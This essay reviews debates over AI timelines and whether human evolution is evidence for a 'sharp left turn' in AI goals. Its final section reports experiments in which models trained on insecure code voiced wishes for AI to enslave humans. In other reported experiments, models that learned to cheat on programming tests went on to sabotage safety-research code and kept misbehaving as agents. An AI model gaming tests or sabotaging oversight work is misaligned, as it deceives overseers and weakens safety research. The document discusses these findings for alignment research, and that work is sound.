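### Why the forecast changed

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that her central date was now about 20 years too late, but that the choice of anchor did not cause the error. Using only the anchor for a neural network that gets feedback within hours or days would barely have changed her result, because the lowest and highest anchors roughly cancelled out.

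Cotra's biggest error was in forecasting how fast algorithms would improve, the part she said she had spent the least time on. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on a transformative model because researchers couldn't aim at it directly. But image recognition turned out to be an easy task with few improvements left to find, and algorithms for the leading AI systems improved much faster, about threefold a year. Together with growth in computing power, this made training about 10.7 times more effective each year, compared with the roughly 3.6 times Cotra had expected.

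A difference in growth rates matters enormously over such distances. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI as about 12 orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the time to cross it is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. The analyst John Crox made a fuller calculation with a later version of Cotra's model, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

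These corrections bring the forecast closer to what many people in the field now expect, but that doesn't show it was right. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so nobody can check her central date yet.

Her low anchors have come closer to being tested. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations at 2020 efficiency. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and no model has yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The lifetime anchor therefore looks less likely than it did, though it always gave a 50% chance that the compute required would be above its median.

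Alexander finds that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s, but that the change of method he predicted had not happened by early 2026. Progress had instead followed fairly predictable trends and accelerated around 2024, when models began doing more computation before they answered.

### Genetic fitness and contraception

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the other prediction, which concerns goals, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an "optimiser" if it searches among possibilities for those that score well on some objective. Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, including copies in its relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out routines that evolution has selected. But evolution also produced humans, who search among possible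 plans to get what they want, which is mostly food, sex, comfort and respect rather than fitness.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why an optimiser might adopt a substitute goal. An infant who cared only about fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its expected number of descendants. Disliking pain is much easier, and for most of history it led to similar behaviour. Gradient descent might likewise settle on a goal that is easy to compute and correlates with high scores in training. Once circumstances change, pursuing the substitute can stop serving the original objective, as when people enjoy sex while using contraception.

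In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend quickly to many new areas, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't extend with them. He calls this a sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate and mated by instinct and couldn't have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they didn't start pursuing it, and they invented condoms, which work against it.

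*The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes a simple version of the argument. Evolution resembles the loss function that engineers train a model on, humans don't want to minimise that loss, and therefore AI systems won't want to minimise theirs. The article objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray. This is true, but the argument requires only a process that selects for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another.

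A single case shows that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether gradient descent is likely to do it. Evolution also didn't make humans completely indifferent to fitness, since many people want children. *Evolution Solved Alignment* goes further and counts humans as a success in evolutionary terms. It notes that our species is now extremely numerous, even though devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old.

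The size of the human population is good evidence that people's desires served fitness well for a long time, but Soares's claim is about what happens once abilities outgrow the conditions that shaped those desires. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, observes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that cultures in which people have few children used to limit their own growth, and have become much more common as cultural change has sped up.

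### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that none of this is evidence about AI training. The essay later won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report.

His explanation of humanity's rapid rise begins with how wasteful evolution was. An animal's learning dies with it, apart from a slight effect on which genes become more common. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Culture then allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. If only one part in 10,000 survived, then

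1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000

so culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, human abilities took off because learning had begun to accumulate, and nothing sudden had to happen inside any individual brain.

AI developers have no similar reserve to release. They put most of the computation into training one large network and keep the result, rather than running billions of steps of learning inside each step of an outer search and then deleting the learner. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other manufacturers have nothing to learn from this because they can avoid using landmines.

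Figures from a current language model support Pope's argument. The GPT-3 paper treats pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. On that view, the outer loop of DeepSeek's larger V4 model processed 33 million times as much text as its inner loop can process for any one prompt. In Pope's account of humans, by contrast, the inner loop has about a billion times as many updates as the outer loop. This contrast would weaken if a company found a way to make in-context learning accumulate across users, because a deployed model may process vast amounts of text in total.

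Pope makes a related point about contraception. A model that behaves well in training and badly in use is one network meeting new inputs. Modern people, however, each learned from birth in the modern world, using reward circuits that their genes helped to build. Differences between ancient and modern people are therefore differences between two training runs, and they don't show what a trained network will do in an unfamiliar situation. Evolution also had no way to correct the learner after setting it up, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

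This is a strong objection to a literal reading of the analogy, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry. Even with direct correction at every step, several internal goals might produce equally good behaviour on the training data. Gradient descent could then settle on any of them, and the difference would appear only later. Neither the analogy nor Pope's criticism shows whether this tends to happen, which depends on the networks and the data.

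### Byrnes's objection to the evolution comparison

Byrnes had already questioned the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as the part of a Pac-Man program that chooses the moves, from an outer one, such as the gradient descent that improves it. People who compare training to evolution expect the outer algorithm to produce an inner one that is itself a general learner, as evolution produced the brain. Byrnes thought this unlikely because people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he expected them to write the one behind human-level AI too. He instead compared the programmers' work to evolution and training to learning within a lifetime.

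In-context learning complicates this, because nobody wrote the procedure by which GPT-3 learned a task from its prompt. But Byrnes means a system that permanently understands a subject better after reading a book about it. His objection is therefore stronger against treating today's models as finished brains than against the claim that training can produce learners at all.

Comparing training with a lifetime instead of evolution also doesn't make unwanted goals less likely. Byrnes compares programmers with a designer who gives people a taste for sweetness, which works well until somebody invents fizzy drinks. The drives that his steering subsystem supplies are only rough guides to what its designer would want, and a programmer's reward function might be too. A system can learn goals its makers didn't intend under either comparison. However, the lifetime comparison is a better guide to where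 developers could step in, since they can change rewards and examples while the system is learning.

### Whether evolution is evidence at all

Mowshowitz rejected Pope's strongest conclusion, that forecasters should stop referring to evolution altogether. He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, we would surely worry less about AI, so what we actually observe must be some evidence.

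Bayes' rule makes the disagreement clearer. Let H be the claim that AI will go through a sharp left turn, and E the history of human evolution. Then

odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

If human history would be 90 per cent likely when H is true and 60 per cent likely when H is false, observing that history raises the odds of H by half. Pope in effect treats the two probabilities as equal, which leaves the odds unchanged. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response defends this by arguing that causes common to both cases, such as the laws of physics, can play different roles in each. The same human history could have happened in a world where AI training is entirely safe.

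That reply works only if we understand both processes well enough to rule out any important shared cause. Mowshowitz is right that explaining one episode doesn't normally make it useless as evidence. But his test is whether evolution has any relevance at all, and evidence that shifts the odds only slightly would pass. Passing that test can't justify confident predictions about when AI will become dangerous.

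Pope left open two routes to very rapid progress: AI systems could help with AI research, or they could look for new data to train on. Mowshowitz replied that these look a lot like people working out how to teach one another, which is how Pope explains humanity's leap. Mowshowitz also argued that the inner learner need not be billions of times stronger than the outer process, as long as it is better at the relevant tasks. He thought a transition that took AI a few years would still be very sharp compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation.

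One commenter on Pope's essay objected that human progress sped up again with agriculture, long after culture had begun. Another, in the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, cited the scientific revolution and suggested that an AI might reach a similar threshold once it could reliably build one insight on another. If they are right, the start of cultural transmission doesn't fully explain humanity's rise, although both later changes also depended on accumulated knowledge.

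Byrnes proposed a different route, in which a system teaches itself without new data. He wrote that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero also improved by practice alone and became superhuman within days. The language models of 2023 couldn't teach themselves this way, and Byrnes thought progress might be abrupt once somebody made it work. One reply was that a system can teach itself only where it judges answers better than it produces them, as in games and mathematics. If so, self-teaching may spread one subject at a time, as people find reliable ways to judge answers.

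### Evidence from trained models

Human evolution shows that selecting for an objective can produce an agent that doesn't pursue it. Experiments on language models themselves are needed to find out whether their training tends to do this, and whether their good behaviour fails as their abilities grow.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Pope had expected that training a model to do something in one situation would mainly make it do similar things in similar situations, but here the effect spread much further.

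But training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. That implication probably comes from the pretraining text, in which people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to behave badly in other ways too. The view of pretraining as cultural inheritance gives a reason to expect this result, which the evolution comparison does not.

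In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly elsewhere. In 12 per cent of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still behaved badly when working as an agent.

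That last finding supports Soares's concern that training can produce good behaviour that holds only in familiar settings. Another result favours Pope. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Developers can look for a failure and change the training to prevent it, which evolution could not do. However, the researchers supplied both the cheats and the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often such problems arise when nobody sets them up.

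Neither experiment tested the claim that good behaviour breaks down during a rapid gain in ability. To test it, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models by the same method, give them tasks unfamiliar to all of them, and measure ability and good behaviour separately. If ability rose from one model to the next while good behaviour stayed level or fell, that would support Soares's prediction without relying on the comparison with apes.
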